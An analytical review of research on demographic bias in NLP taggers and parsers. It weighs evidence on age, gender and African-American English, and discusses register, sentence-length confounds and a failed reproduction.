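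"Domain" is a poor term for discussing demographic bias because it covers register and dialect as well as topic and medium. Eisenstein makes a related objection to "domain adaptation", in which researchers adjust a program trained on one kind of text to work on another. When this is applied to social media, he writes, "we confuse a medium with a coherent domain". Plank's figures support the objection. The best version of the tagger got 92.3 per cent of words right on one sample of tweets, as good as its result on emails, but only 67.2 per cent on another. In the harder sample, 52 per cent of the words were unknown, against 28 per cent in the easier one. Some of the difference may come from the harder sample's labels, because contractions are split in the Treebank but not in that sample. Even so, the 25-point gap between the two samples of tweets is larger than most of the gaps between media.

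Register alone can have a large effect. Plank quotes a finding by Silveira and colleagues that commands are about a hundred times as common in a treebank of web text as in newswire. People of all ages and classes give commands, but financial reporters seldom print them.

Eisenstein compared several kinds of text with the Penn Treebank by measuring the share of adjacent word pairs that never occur in it. The share was 64 per cent for a random sample of tweets and 48 per cent for both American political blogs and the comments readers left under them. For *Infinite Jest*, a 1996 novel by David Foster Wallace, it was 55.5 per cent. Wallace was a university-educated American man, like many of the Journal's reporters, and he had a professional publisher, yet by this measure his novel is further from the Journal than the blog comments are. The blogs' political subject matter may explain part of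 this difference, in which case an effect of topic could easily be mistaken for an effect of authorship.

The date of a text has a smaller effect, at least over short periods. In Eisenstein's data, 24.4 per cent of word pairs in tweets were absent from tweets written a month earlier. The figure never rose above 25.2 per cent for gaps of up to about two years. The two decades between the Treebank's articles and the first studies of tweets could matter more, particularly for names.

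### A journalist's text message and a teenager's news report

Two cases show why author and register need separate treatment. A 50-year-old journalist texting a friend has the same age, education and job as newswire authors, but the message has no editor and may drop pronouns, capitals and full stops. A teenager writing a report for a newspaper competition differs demographically from those authors. But if the teenager follows the conventions of news and an editor corrects the copy, the report should be easy for a program trained on the Journal to process.

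Suppose that a tagger makes the following errors on their writing. The figures are again invented.

| | Edited news report | Text message |
|---|---|---|
| Journalist | 3% | 15% |
| Teenager | 4% | 19% |

The tagger's error rate is 16 points higher on the teenager's message than on the journalist's report, but 12 of those points also appear when the journalist switches from a report to a message. The error rates on the two people's messages differ by only 4 points, and those on their news reports by 1. Someone who compares only the journalist's report with the teenager's message may therefore attribute the whole difference to bias against the young.

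The author's effect is smaller in the news reports because people use fewer informal and dialect forms in formal settings. A test on formal writing could therefore find no gap between two groups even when results on their private messages differ greatly. For the same reason, group membership is an imperfect guide to the errors a person will encounter. When a speaker of AAE writes a job application in standard English, for example, its grammar causes few tagging errors.

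Editing a report into standard prose does not change the names in it. A program that recognises the names of 1990s companies and politicians may therefore miss those in a teenager's report about a new video game, however well the report is edited. The cause would be topic and date, although interest in the topic may itself be related to age.

### The fall from news to Twitter

Eisenstein cites two well-known results from the early 2010s to show how badly language technology handled social media. The accuracy of Stanford's part-of-speech tagger fell from 97 per cent on the Wall Street Journal to 85 per cent on tweets, and its named entity recogniser's combined score for precision and recall fell from 86 on the CoNLL-2003 test to 44 on tweets. Newer systems have long since replaced both, but writers on bias still use comparisons of this kind.

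The tagging figures come from programs trained on different kinds of text. Gimpel, Schneider and colleagues (2011) reported the 85 per cent in *Part-of-Speech Tagging for Twitter*, using their own set of 25 tags for tweets. Because these tags differed from the Treebank's, the team could not use Stanford's news-trained tagger and retrained it on 1,000 tweets. The result therefore shows how hard the tweets were for a program trained on tweets. When another annotator labelled 72 of the tweets from scratch, the labels matched the earlier ones on 92.2 per cent of words, so even people fell well short of 97 per cent.

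In *Named Entity Recognition in Tweets*, Ritter, Clark and colleagues (2011) tested the news-trained tagger on 800 tweets. It tagged 80 per cent of the words correctly, so its accuracy was about 17 points lower than on news, a larger fall than the 12 points in the usual comparison.

Ritter and colleagues also reported the figure of 44 for names, which measures only whether the program found where each name began and ended. The CoNLL-2003 score of 86 also required the right type of name, so the comparison understates the fall in that respect. On the other hand, the tweets contained many names of products, bands and films, which the program's news training had barely covered. The program found only 35 per cent of the names, although 62 per cent of its answers were right.

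The falls in performance were large, but most of the causes that Ritter and colleagues identify have no obvious link to any group of people. They are habits that a Journal reporter might well share when writing on a phone. Unreliable capitalisation caused confusion between common nouns and names, and 8 per cent of the tweets had no capitals at all. The tagger labelled 39 per cent of interjections as common nouns. Many tweets began with a verb and left out "I", as in "watchng american dad". The recogniser labelled "Yess" as an organisation.

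Demographic differences could still account for part of the fall. Eisenstein reports that American Twitter users at the time were more likely than the general population to be young adults or members of minorities, and that many non-standard spellings and abbreviations were strongly linked to particular places and groups. Twitter's 140-character limit, a popular rival explanation, does not fit the data well. If the limit were the cause, writers would be expected to shorten words mainly when running out of room, but messages with "bout" averaged 74.5 characters and those with "about" averaged 88.9.

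Hovy goes further and suggests that domain may in some cases be a secondary effect of demographics. If so, social media text is hard partly because different people write it, and setting register aside means ignoring part of the bias. That may be right for some differences between news and tweets. But when author, register, editing, topic and date all change together, a comparison supports Hovy's suggestion no more than its opposite.

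### A test for a demographic gap

A proper test for a performance gap runs one program on texts from the same medium, written for the same purpose at about the same time, by people who differ in the attribute under study. There is a gap if the program makes more mistakes on one group's texts and the difference is too large to be due to chance. Researchers have run such tests for age, gender and dialect.

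Even on a single website, men and women may write different kinds of text. In the reviews Hovy used, men wrote most often about computers and accessories and women about pets. A program with more computing terms than pet terms in its vocabulary would have looked biased against women. For topic identification, Hovy therefore used only the five most frequent topics that occurred in both groups, with equal numbers of examples from men and women for each. But this matching can hide a real disadvantage. If women do write more about pets, a program that fails on text about pets serves them worse.

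The same difficulty arises with register. Suppose a tagger makes 4 per cent errors on formal text and 16 per cent on informal text, whoever wrote it. If 20 per cent of group A's writing and 60 per cent of group B's is informal, the average error is 6.4 per cent for A and 11.2 per cent for B. Group B gets worse service even though the matched test finds no gap. The remedy is to add more informal text from anybody, including journalists. Recruiting authors from group B to write news would not help. The matched test is therefore the right way to check the critics' claim about authors, but the unmatched average better measures what users experience.

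The test also needs correct labels and enough text. If annotators misread one group's grammar, the program will lose points for right answers or gain them for wrong ones. Suppose the error rates are 10 and 12 per cent on 1,000 words from each group. The standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points, so a gap of 2 points could easily be chance. With 10,000 words from each group, the standard error falls to about 0.4 points. In practice researchers need more words than that, because errors in the same sentence tend to occur together.

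Finding a gap does not prove that the training text caused it. One group's writing may be harder to analyse, for instance because its sentences are longer or more ambiguous, and then a program trained on any corpus would do worse on it. To separate these explanations, researchers need to train the same program on each group's writing in turn, keeping the amount and kind of text the same. If the gap shrinks or reverses when the training authors change, the choice of authors caused at least part of it.

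## Evidence on age and gender

Hovy and Søgaard's experiment on age comes close to a proper test for a demographic gap, because all its test texts come from one website and serve one purpose. They trained taggers on the Wall Street Journal and on TIGER, then ran them on British and German customer reviews of companies on Trustpilot. They knew each reviewer's age, gender and location. The reviews are less formal than news but less inventive than most social media posts.

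### Older and younger reviewers

To keep dialect from distorting the comparison, Hovy and Søgaard chose two regions in each country, those whose reviews fitted their taggers' statistics best and worst. In each region they sampled 200 reviews each from women under 35, men under 35, women over 45 and men over 45. They used two tagging programs, TreeTagger and CRF++, so that the results would not depend on the quirks of one. The table gives the percentage of words each program tagged correctly.

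| Reviewers | German, TreeTagger | German, CRF++ | English, TreeTagger | English, CRF++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 87.42 | 85.93 | 87.92 | 88.23 |
| Over 45 | 89.39 | 87.04 | 88.26 | 88.40 |
| Women | 88.21 | 86.78 | 87.97 | 88.08 |
| Men | 88.53 | 86.11 | 88.19 | 88.55 |

Both programs did better on the older group in both languages. Averaged over the two programs, accuracy in English was 88.08 per cent for the younger group and 88.33 for the older. In German it was 86.68 and 88.22. Three of the four differences were statistically significant. The German gap means about 15 extra errors in every 1,000 words that younger people write, and the English gap means two or three.

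The English age result is less certain than the word "significant" suggests. Hovy and Søgaard describe their test set both as 600 annotated sentences per language and as 200 reviews from each of eight groups, which would make 1,600 reviews. They discarded sentences of more than 100 words, so 600 sentences could supply at most 30,000 words for each age group. Even with that many words, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.27 points, and the larger of the two English age gaps is only 0.34. Neither gap could be significant unless the test set was much bigger than 600 sentences. Dividing the same English reviews by gender produces a larger gap with CRF++, 0.47 points in men's favour, yet the only significant gender difference Hovy and Søgaard mention is a German one, in favour of women.

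Plank's re-test of the English reviews gives the age gap some support. Plank trained other taggers on the Journal, and all of them did better on the older group. TnT, an older statistical program, got 86.11 per cent of words right for the under-35s and 86.73 for the over-45s. A neural network that used only whole words scored 85.06 and 85.81. A version that also used the letters inside each word was the most accurate, scoring 86.53 and 87.70, but it also had the widest gap of the three, at 1.17 points. Better technology had therefore not removed the difference. However, Plank used the same reviews as Hovy and Søgaard, so any peculiarity of their sample would affect both results.

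The taggers were much less accurate on both age groups than on news. Plank's best tagger scored 97.85 per cent on held-out articles from the Journal, about 10 points more than on the older reviewers and 11 more than on the younger ones. Most of the accuracy lost because younger reviewers don't write like the Journal is therefore lost on older reviewers too.

### Grammar or unknown words

Hovy and Søgaard found no sign that young people's slang, the obvious explanation, caused the gap. Sentences with more unknown words had more errors, but the younger reviewers used such words no more often than the older ones, and by Plank's count they used slightly fewer.

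Hovy and Søgaard therefore looked at grammar, using pairs of neighbouring tags. "I ordered", for example, is a pronoun followed by a verb, whatever the actual words are. They counted how often each pair occurred in the younger group's reviews, the older group's reviews and the training text, and compared the results with a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(b) log [P(b) / Q(b)]

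Here b is a pair of tags, and P(b) and Q(b) are its shares of all pairs in the two texts. The measure is zero if every pair has the same share in both texts and grows as the shares diverge.

In English, the younger group's reviews diverged from the Journal by 3.24 × 10⁻⁵ and the older group's by 2.36 × 10⁻⁵, so the younger group's were over a third further from the training text. The two groups' reviews diverged from each other by only 0.186 × 10⁻⁵. By this measure, each group was at least twelve times as far from the Journal as from the other group.

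The Journal had more sequences built around nouns, such as one noun directly after another, while reviews by people of all ages had more built around verbs. Younger reviewers used even more verb sequences, with more particles such as the "up" in "give up". Older reviewers used more noun sequences, as the newspaper did. *Cross-lingual syntactic variation over age and gender* (Johannsen, Hovy and Søgaard, 2015), an earlier study, is consistent with these findings. It reduced sentences to their grammatical relations, without the words, and found that these structures still correlated with the writer's age and gender, often in several languages.

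This is good evidence that the age groups write differently, but it doesn't establish that the grammatical difference caused the extra errors. If grammar were the cause, the language with the bigger grammatical difference should also have the bigger accuracy gap. Hovy and Søgaard found the reverse. In German, the younger group was further from the training text than the older group, but by less than in English, while the accuracy gap was about six times as large.

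The errors involved grammar, vocabulary and spelling. In the younger Germans' reviews, the taggers often mistook verbs for nouns, partly because informal German can drop the opening pronoun, as in "Kann mich nicht beschweren" ("Can't complain"). The sentence then starts with a capitalised verb, which resembles a noun because German capitalises all its nouns. Hovy and Søgaard also blame misspellings and English loanwords. In English, the two age groups' errors mostly fell on the same kinds of word, with the clear exception of emoticons. The taggers mislabelled some of the younger group's emoticons and none of the older group's, though the older group used fewer.

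### Does newswire favour older people because of its authors?

Hovy and Søgaard conclude that common training sets bias language tools "towards the language of older people". The gap they measured could have at least three causes, only one of which is the age of the people who wrote the news.

Register is one alternative explanation, because younger reviewers may write less formally. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of how language models guess a writer's age, makes the general point that formal register and older authorship often go together in natural text. Using a single website reduces this problem but does not remove it, because people can write a formal or a chatty review of the same shop.

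The other rival explanation is the date of the articles. Suppose that the reviews date from 2014. A reviewer who was 50 that year was 25 in 1989, when the Journal published the treebank's articles, and a 25-year-old reviewer had just been born. If people largely keep the language of their youth, the older reviewers' writing should resemble text from 1989. This would be true even if everyone in the Journal's newsroom had been 25, because those reporters would belong to the same generation as the over-45s on Trustpilot. Hovy and Søgaard name the age of the datasets as one reason for the younger group's lower accuracy.

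The choice of age groups makes it hard to tell these explanations apart. Hovy and Søgaard chose under 35 and over 45 to get groups of equal size, ten years apart. They also suggest that retired people often depart from standard language, as the young do, but by keeping to older norms. If accuracy followed that pattern, it would peak in mid-career and fall in retirement. Their test can't reveal such a peak because it leaves out everyone from 35 to 45 and groups workers of 50 with pensioners of 75.

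A less serious worry is that the English taggers were trained on an American newspaper and tested on British reviews. Hovy and Søgaard think this is unlikely to matter, because they saw no marked effect of gender or region and the German results followed the same pattern. The German results are the stronger evidence, since the training and test texts came from the same country. Differences between British and American English probably lowered accuracy for both age groups in the English data, but they would create an age gap only if one group's English was more American than the other's.

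The right remedy depends on the cause of the gap. If the cause is date, newer articles by the same sort of journalist would narrow the gap. If it is register, informal text by people of any age would narrow it. Recruiting younger authors is the right remedy only if age itself matters. Distinguishing these explanations would require taggers trained on different texts, such as news from 1989, news from the 2010s, and reviews by each age group. Hovy and Søgaard varied only the test text, so their experiment does not fully support their advice to consider demographics when choosing training data.

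Other researchers have come closer to that design, though not for age itself. Balusu, Merghani and Eisenstein (2018), in *Stylistic Variation in Social Media Part-of-Speech Tagging*, mapped a tagger's errors onto a social network and found that they clustered in some parts of it. Accuracy also depended on training the tagger on a balanced sample of the network rather than on texts from one narrow community. These results support the idea that the choice of authors matters, but they do not show whether age, gender, place or topic is responsible, since online communities can differ in all of these at once.

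Giving the tagger information about the author has proved less useful. Balusu and colleagues combined several specialised models, each tied to a region of the network, and got no improvement in tagging. Lynn, Son and Kulkarni (2017), in *Human Centered NLP with User-Factor Adaptation*, adapted programs to each writer using factors that included age, gender and personality. They found significant gains on three of the five tasks they tried, but not on tagging. The gains reached 3.4 points for detecting sarcasm, 3.0 for identifying a writer's stance, and 1.2 for the grammatical task of deciding what a prepositional phrase belongs to (for example, who has the telescope in "she saw the man with the telescope").

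### Men's and women's sentences in the Journal

Hovy and Søgaard's gender results do not fit the simplest version of the critics' argument. Men wrote about three-quarters of the Journal's sentences with a known author and about four-fifths of TIGER's, so on that argument both taggers should favour men, and more strongly in German. Men's reviews did score 0.34 points higher on average in English, but women's scored 0.18 points higher in German.

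Garimella and colleagues took a more direct approach and varied the gender of the authors in the training data. They matched articles in the Penn Treebank to their writers and made three training sets with equal numbers of sentences, one by women, one by men and one mixed. They trained SyntaxNet, Google's neural tagger and parser, on each set. They then tested each version on 728 new sentences from each of the same three categories and averaged the results of 25 runs. No author's sentences appeared in both training and test data, so the program could not score better by having learned a particular journalist's habits.

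The percentages of words tagged correctly were as follows.

| Trained on | Women's sentences | Men's sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Women's sentences | 95.90 | 95.03 |
| Men's sentences | 95.47 | 96.08 |
| A mixture | 95.96 | 95.47 |

Taggers and parsers did best on women's sentences when trained on both genders, and on men's sentences when trained on men alone. Garimella and colleagues concluded that women's syntax is resilient, because the tools handled it well whatever their training. They wrote that men had "lucked out". The Journal's imbalance towards male writers gave the tools the training they needed for men's sentences, and a balanced corpus might have made them worse for male writers.

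Even at face value, this result is a problem for the case against newswire. A parser trained only on men's sentences scored 83.12 per cent on women's sentences, and one trained only on women's scored 83.17. On these figures, leaving women out of the training text lowered parsing accuracy on their sentences by only 0.05 percentage points.

The tagging differences may also have less to do with grammar than Garimella and colleagues supposed. The largest differences were in proper nouns. On men's sentences, the tagger trained on men's writing got 95.26 per cent of proper nouns right, and the one trained on women's got 90.10. On women's sentences, they got 91.60 and 94.97 per cent. If one word in ten is a proper noun, names account for about half of the gap between the two taggers on men's sentences and about three-quarters of it on women's. A reporter who covers airlines will write different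 names from one who covers banks. Garimella and colleagues argue that topic was not the cause, because men's and women's articles had similar shares of ten automatically identified topics, with a correlation of 0.85, but ten topics are too broad to show which companies a reporter writes about.

### A failed reproduction

Surveys of bias in language technology cited the paper, and other researchers used it as evidence that gender bias extends to grammar. But Garimella and colleagues had reported no tests of statistical significance, and most of their differences were below one percentage point. Go and Falenska therefore ran the parsing experiments again. SyntaxNet no longer worked on current software, so they rebuilt its design. They trained each model six times from different random starting points and tested whether the differences were larger than chance would produce. They then repeated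 the work on TIGER, where they also tried a second type of parser. SyntaxNet builds a sentence's structure step by step as it processes the words, while the second type scores possible links between words and searches for the best complete structure.

The table shows the percentage of words for which each parser found both the right governing word and the right relation to it.

| Test sentences | Trained on | Garimella and colleagues, English | Go and Falenska, English | Go and Falenska, German, step by step | Go and Falenska, German, whole structure |
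|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's | Women's | 83.17 | 85.24 | 76.67 | 75.72 |
| Women's | Men's | 83.12 | 84.58 | 76.66 | 75.04 |
| Women's | Mixed | 83.46 | 85.11 | 77.10 | 75.30 |
| Men's | Women's | 81.15 | 83.03 | 73.02 | 72.36 |
| Men's | Men's | 83.21 | 83.70 | 73.89 | 73.37 |
| Men's | Mixed | 82.53 | 83.73 | 74.01 | 73.31 |

None of the new columns shows the original pattern, in which women's sentences did best after mixed training and men's did best after training on men's sentences. In the English reproduction, the pattern was reversed. Women's sentences did best after training on women's sentences, and men's did best after mixed training, though the margin for men's was only 0.03 points. The results varied with the language and the type of parser, and only some of the differences were significant.

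One result did hold in every new experiment. Women's sentences were easier to parse than men's, whatever the training. Go and Falenska traced this to the way Garimella and colleagues had made the sets equal in size, a procedure they had copied. Men had written more than twice as many sentences as women, so most of the men's had to go. The procedure for choosing which to keep was:

1. Sort the women's sentences and the men's sentences from longest to shortest.
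2. For each woman's sentence, take a man's sentence of similar length. (Go and Falenska allowed a difference of 15 per cent. Garimella and colleagues give 15 per cent in their description but 25 per cent in their formula.)
3. If no man's sentence qualifies, take the next one on the list that has between 5 and 30 words.

The sorting probably makes the method unfair, even though the tolerance allows both longer and shorter matches. There are far more men's sentences than women's at every length, so as the procedure works down from the longest sentences, it nearly always finds an unused man's sentence close to the upper limit and takes it.

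An invented example shows the effect. Three sentences by women have 20, 18 and 16 words, and seven by men have 23, 22, 20, 18, 16, 14 and 13, so both groups average 18. With a tolerance of 15 per cent, the woman's 20-word sentence can be matched with a man's sentence of up to 23 words, and the procedure takes the 23-word one. For her 18-word sentence the limit is 20.7, so the procedure skips the 22-word sentence and takes the 20-word one. For the 16-word sentence the limit is 18.4, and the procedure takes the 18-word one. The chosen men's sentences average 20.3 words, compared with 18 for all the men's sentences and for the women's.

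The Journal data changed in much the same way. Men's sentences were on average 0.24 words shorter than women's before the balancing and 3.19 words longer afterwards. In TIGER, they went from 0.13 words shorter to 2.41 words longer. In the original English data, about 28 per cent of both men's and women's sentences had more than 30 words; after the balancing, 40 per cent of the men's did. The difference in length was already visible in the 2019 paper, which lists 202,144 words for the men's balanced set and 175,107 for the women's, in the same number of sentences.

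Parsers make more mistakes in long sentences, which have more words far from the root and more links between distant words. A preparation step left the men's test set with longer sentences, which made it harder to parse. The men's training set also had about 15 per cent more words and included more long sentences for the parser to learn from.

The flaw does not fully explain the original pattern, because Go and Falenska used the same procedure and did not reproduce it. Chance or some detail of the old software must also have played a part. In every column of their table, each gender's sentences scored higher after training on that gender than after training on the other, by between 0.01 and about 2 points. Go and Falenska do not pursue this result. Selection bias would produce it, but so would the flaw, since the women's training and test sentences were both short and the men's were both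 long. Deciding between the two explanations would require sets with properly matched lengths, and Go and Falenska parsed only the distorted sets.

*Gender bias in dependency parsing* (2023), a thesis that preceded Go and Falenska's paper, concludes cautiously that the original results "do not prove the existence of gender bias in dependency parsing", though they don't rule it out either. Go and Falenska did not re-run the tagging experiments, which used the same unbalanced sets. Sentence length should matter less in tagging, because a tagger relies mostly on nearby words, but the men's training set still had more words, and the original paper did not test the tagging differences for significance.

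### Later tests on language models

Later researchers studied a related question in language models, which learn by predicting words. They compared the models' guesses for a missing word with the answers of people of known age and gender, to see whose answers the guesses matched. This measures whose word choices a model shares, not how well it analyses their sentences. The models had also learned from much more than news, so the results are only indirect evidence about newswire.

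The findings on age only partly fit Hovy and Søgaard's pattern. In *Sociolectal Analysis of Pretrained Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compared 17 English models with the answers of 307 people, whom they divided by age (at 38), gender, race and education. The models matched young non-white men worst, but they also matched older white people poorly. The gap between the best- and worst-matched groups ranged from 3.6 to 10 points, depending on the model. However, dividing 307 people into 16 groups left five groups with four members or fewer, and a couple of unusual respondents could greatly change the result for a group that small.

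Cabello Piqueras and Søgaard (2022), in *Are Pretrained Multilingual Models Equally Fair Across Languages?*, recruited 240 people, with equal numbers of men and women, to complete sentences from the European Parliament in English, French, German and Spanish. The three models tested did not consistently match men's answers better than women's. Averaged over the four languages, the most accurate model gave the same answer as native-speaking women 18.2 per cent of the time and as native-speaking men 16.9 per cent. Another model had almost no gap between these two groups, and the third matched the men slightly more often. In the two better models, the gap between native and non-native speakers was more visible than the gap between men and women. In German, the most accurate model matched native speakers of either sex in over 20 per cent of cases and non-native speakers in 15 per cent or fewer.

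## Evidence on dialect and country

Dialect affects accuracy much more than age or gender did in Hovy and Søgaard's reviews. On tweets in African-American English (AAE), some widely used programs scored 13 to 21 points lower than on other American tweets.

### How AAE differs from standard English

Millions of Americans speak African-American English (AAE). Most have ties to African-American communities, though some are not African American themselves. The dialect has ways of placing an action in time that standard English lacks. The examples below are from tweets in Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, and Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*.

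| Feature | Example | Standard English |
|---|---|---|
| "be" for a repeated action | I be tripping | I keep overreacting |
| "gon" for the future | then she gon be single | then she is going to be single |
| "done" for a completed action | I done laughed so hard | I have laughed so hard |
| no "is" or "are" | he woke | he is woke (politically aware) |
| "finna" for the near future | my phone finna die | my phone is about to die |

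A parser trained on the Wall Street Journal has had almost no practice with any of these.

AAE pronunciation also affects how people spell online. In *Challenges of studying and processing dialects in social media*, Jørgensen, Hovy and Søgaard (2015) studied three such patterns: a dropped "r" ("brotha", or "wea" for "where"), a changed "th" ("dat", "mouf") and "skr" for "str" ("skreet"). Linguists have reported "skr" only in AAE, but some of the "th" forms also occur in other American dialects.

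### A news tagger and two Twitter taggers

Jørgensen and colleagues collected 79,396 tweets from the summer of 2014, each containing either one of 25 AAE-style spellings or its standard equivalent. A professional annotator tagged 100 tweets containing the AAE-style spellings and 100 containing the standard ones. The team then ran three taggers on these 200 tweets: Stanford's, which was trained on newswire, and GATE and ARK, which were adapted for Twitter. The table shows the percentage of words each tagger labeled correctly.

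| Tagger | AAE tweets | Other tweets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford (newswire) | 61.4 | 74.5 | 13.1 |
| GATE (Twitter) | 79.1 | 83.3 | 4.2 |
| ARK (Twitter) | 77.5 | 77.9 | 0.4 |

This comparison is central to the case against newswire because both the dialect and the training text vary. If AAE tweets were simply harder to tag, the Twitter taggers should have had a similar gap on the same 200 tweets, but their gaps were much smaller. The contrast between Stanford and GATE is especially useful because the two programs are related but were trained on different text. *User-Level Race and Ethnicity Predictors from Twitter Text* (Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar, 2018) describes GATE's tagger as the Stanford tagger's Twitter model. GATE's gap was about two-thirds smaller than Stanford's.

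The result is good evidence against newswire as training text, but weaker evidence that its authorship is the problem, since tweets differ from news in other ways too. The Twitter taggers may have done better because their training data included AAE or because it included informal writing in general. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a tagger trained on tweets with the AAE removed.

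A small gap in accuracy also doesn't guarantee high accuracy. ARK was almost equally accurate on the two sets of tweets, but GATE was more accurate on both.

The samples were small. If the tweets averaged ten words, each set had only about 1,000 words, and the standard error of each gap was about two points. Stanford's gap is far too large to be explained by chance. But ARK's true gap could be anywhere from about 3 points in favour of AAE to 4 points against it, so the difference between the two Twitter taggers may be due to chance.

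Choosing tweets by their spelling probably widened the gap, because every tweet in the AAE set contained at least one word that a news-trained tagger was unlikely to know. In a ten-word tweet, a mistake on that word alone lowers accuracy by ten percentage points. The taggers did mislabel such words, tagging "brotha" variously as an adverb, a verb and a foreign or unclassifiable word. They also made mistakes unrelated to the chosen spellings, such as tagging "finna" as a particle and the adverb "like" as a verb. Jørgensen and colleagues do not report how much each kind of error contributed.

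Some of the tweets may not have been AAE. One of the 25 spellings is "trough" for "through", which anyone might type by accident. People also quote the dialect or comment on it, and Jørgensen and colleagues estimate that they are doing so in about 1 in 20 uses of "bafroom" on Twitter.

The study could also have understated the gap because Jørgensen and colleagues kept only tweets that the program langid.py identified as English. Later work found that langid.py often fails to recognise AAE as English, so the filter may have discarded some of the tweets that were hardest to tag.

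### Finding AAE-like tweets with census data

Blodgett and colleagues wanted a broader sample of AAE than a list of spellings could supply. Twitter does not record its users' race, so they used the places people tweeted from:

1. They took American tweets from 2013 that carried a location. They dropped retweets, messages with links or several hashtags, and accounts with 1,000 or more followers, which left 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users.
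2. They matched each location to a census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents, and looked up the shares of residents who were white, Black, Hispanic and Asian.
3. They averaged these shares over each user's tweets. Someone who tweeted equally often from an area that was 80 per cent Black and one that was 40 per cent Black would get a figure of 60 per cent.
4. They fitted a statistical model that assigns every word in every tweet to one of four vocabularies, one for each population group.
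5. They selected the users with at least 80 per cent of their words in the African-American vocabulary and less than 5 per cent in the Hispanic and Asian ones combined. They made a white-aligned corpus in the same way.

The model in step 4 is a mixed-membership model, which means that a user or a tweet can belong partly to several vocabularies. This suits people who write AAE to some friends and standard English to others. The model goes through the words again and again, and each time assigns word w, in message m by user u, to vocabulary k with a probability proportional to

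(N_wk + β/V) / (N_k + β) × (N_mk + α π_uk) / (N_m + α)

The first fraction measures how typical the word is of the vocabulary. N_wk is the number of times the word is currently assigned to vocabulary k, and N_k is the total number of words assigned to it. β, spread over the V different words, keeps any probability from being zero. The second fraction combines the rest of the message with the neighbourhood. Of the other N_m words in the message, N_mk are assigned to vocabulary k, and π_uk is the group's share of the population in the user's areas. Blodgett and colleagues set α to 10, so the neighbourhood counts as much as ten words of text. Tweets in their samples averaged 9.4 words, so the two kinds of evidence have roughly equal weight.

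Suppose a user's areas are 60 per cent Black and 30 per cent white. In a ten-word tweet, five of the other nine words are assigned to the African-American vocabulary and four to the white vocabulary. The second fraction is then (5 + 6)/19 for the African-American vocabulary and (4 + 3)/19 for the white one, a ratio of 11 to 7. If the tenth word is "the", which is about equally common in both, it goes to the African-American vocabulary 61 per cent of the time. If it is "finna", which we can suppose is 50 times as common in the African-American vocabulary, the ratio becomes 550 to 7 and the figure rises to almost 99 per cent. These percentages leave out the other two vocabularies. Each such assignment makes "finna" a stronger clue in other people's tweets, including those from mixed neighbourhoods.

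An earlier version of the model had only two vocabularies, African-American and other, and Spanish words ended up in the African-American one. In the version with four, most foreign words went to the "Asian" vocabulary, so it is of little use for studying Asian Americans' language. Blodgett and colleagues therefore built only two corpora, an AAE-like one of 830,000 tweets and a white-aligned one of 7.3 million.

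The model had no information about AAE grammar, so grammar could serve as a check. "Be" for repeated actions was 12 times as common in the AAE-like corpus as in the white-aligned one, "gon" 14 times and "done" 9 times. Of 31 AAE spellings from earlier studies, 30 were at least as likely in the African-American vocabulary as in the others. The exception was "brotha", which had apparently passed into general use. "Brotha" was part of the most frequent word pair in Jørgensen and colleagues' data, which is another reason to think their AAE set included tweets by people who don't speak the dialect.

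### Neighbourhood as a substitute for race

A neighbourhood is only a rough guide to a person's race. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar point out that census figures go out of date, that neither Twitter users nor those who share their location are typical of the population, and that people tweet away from home.

To measure how much this matters, they trained two classifiers on the data from Blodgett and colleagues and tested whether these could pick out the 374 African Americans among nearly 4,000 Twitter users who had stated their race in a survey. The measure was the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen African American a higher score than a randomly chosen person from another group. Guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1. The better classifier reached 0.80, compared with 0.87 for one trained on the survey answers. So the neighbourhood data carry information about race,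 but the better classifier still ranks one pair in five wrongly.

Blodgett and O'Connor hesitate to call the two corpora "AAE" and "standard American English", because they are only collections of language that correlates with demographics. The selection also favours heavy dialect users. The AAE-like corpus contains 1.4 per cent of the tweets left after filtering, all from users at the far end of the scale of dialect use. African Americans who tweet mostly in standard English are largely missing, so a gap measured on this corpus is probably larger than the gap for an average Black Twitter user.

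### Parsers on AAE-like tweets

Blodgett and colleagues tested two parsers, Google's SyntaxNet and Stanford's CoreNLP, on 100 tweets drawn at random from each corpus. To cover more tweets in the time they had, they marked only the main word of the first full sentence, usually a verb, and its links to the words that depend directly on it. They measured the share of these links that each parser found and labelled correctly.

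| Parser | AAE-like tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|
| SyntaxNet | 64.0% | 80.4% |
| CoreNLP | 50.0% | 71.0% |

The standard errors of the two gaps are 3.4 and 3.7 points, so chance cannot explain either of them, even with so few tweets.

The annotator labeled the tweets in random order without seeing which corpus each came from, but could see SyntaxNet's own analysis and usually deferred to it in doubtful cases. This probably raised SyntaxNet's score. If doubtful cases were more common in AAE, it also made SyntaxNet's gap look smaller than it was. CoreNLP did not have this advantage, and its gap was larger.

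It is unclear how many of the errors involved dialect grammar. The standard annotation scheme handled AAE well, for instance by treating "done" as an auxiliary verb like "have". The problems Blodgett and colleagues describe for SyntaxNet mostly involve spelling. The program could not split "dont" into "do" and "not", or "ima" into "I am going to", and typically analysed such words as nouns. People of any background leave out apostrophes, so more informal text from anyone would help with "dont", but "ima" and "finna" need text from people who use them.

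The test also lacks the comparison with programs trained on tweets that made the tagging experiment so informative. Blodgett and colleagues expected a parser trained on randomly chosen tweets to treat the groups more equally, but they did not test one. Blodgett and others built a parser for AAE tweets in 2018, two years after Jørgensen's team published a tagger for the dialect.

### English that programs take for Danish

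Before analysing tweets, researchers often use a language identifier to discard those that aren't in English. If it mistakes African American English (AAE) for another language, the results leave out people who write in AAE.

The free program langid.py identifies which of 97 languages a text is in. Lui and Baldwin (2012) explain in *langid.py* that it counts sequences of one to four bytes (in English, each byte is one character) and calculates which language is most likely to produce them. Unusual spelling can easily mislead this method. Blodgett and O'Connor give the example "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!", which langid.py classified as Danish with more than 99.9 per cent confidence. Here "af" is an intensifier and "den" means "then", but both are also everyday Danish words.

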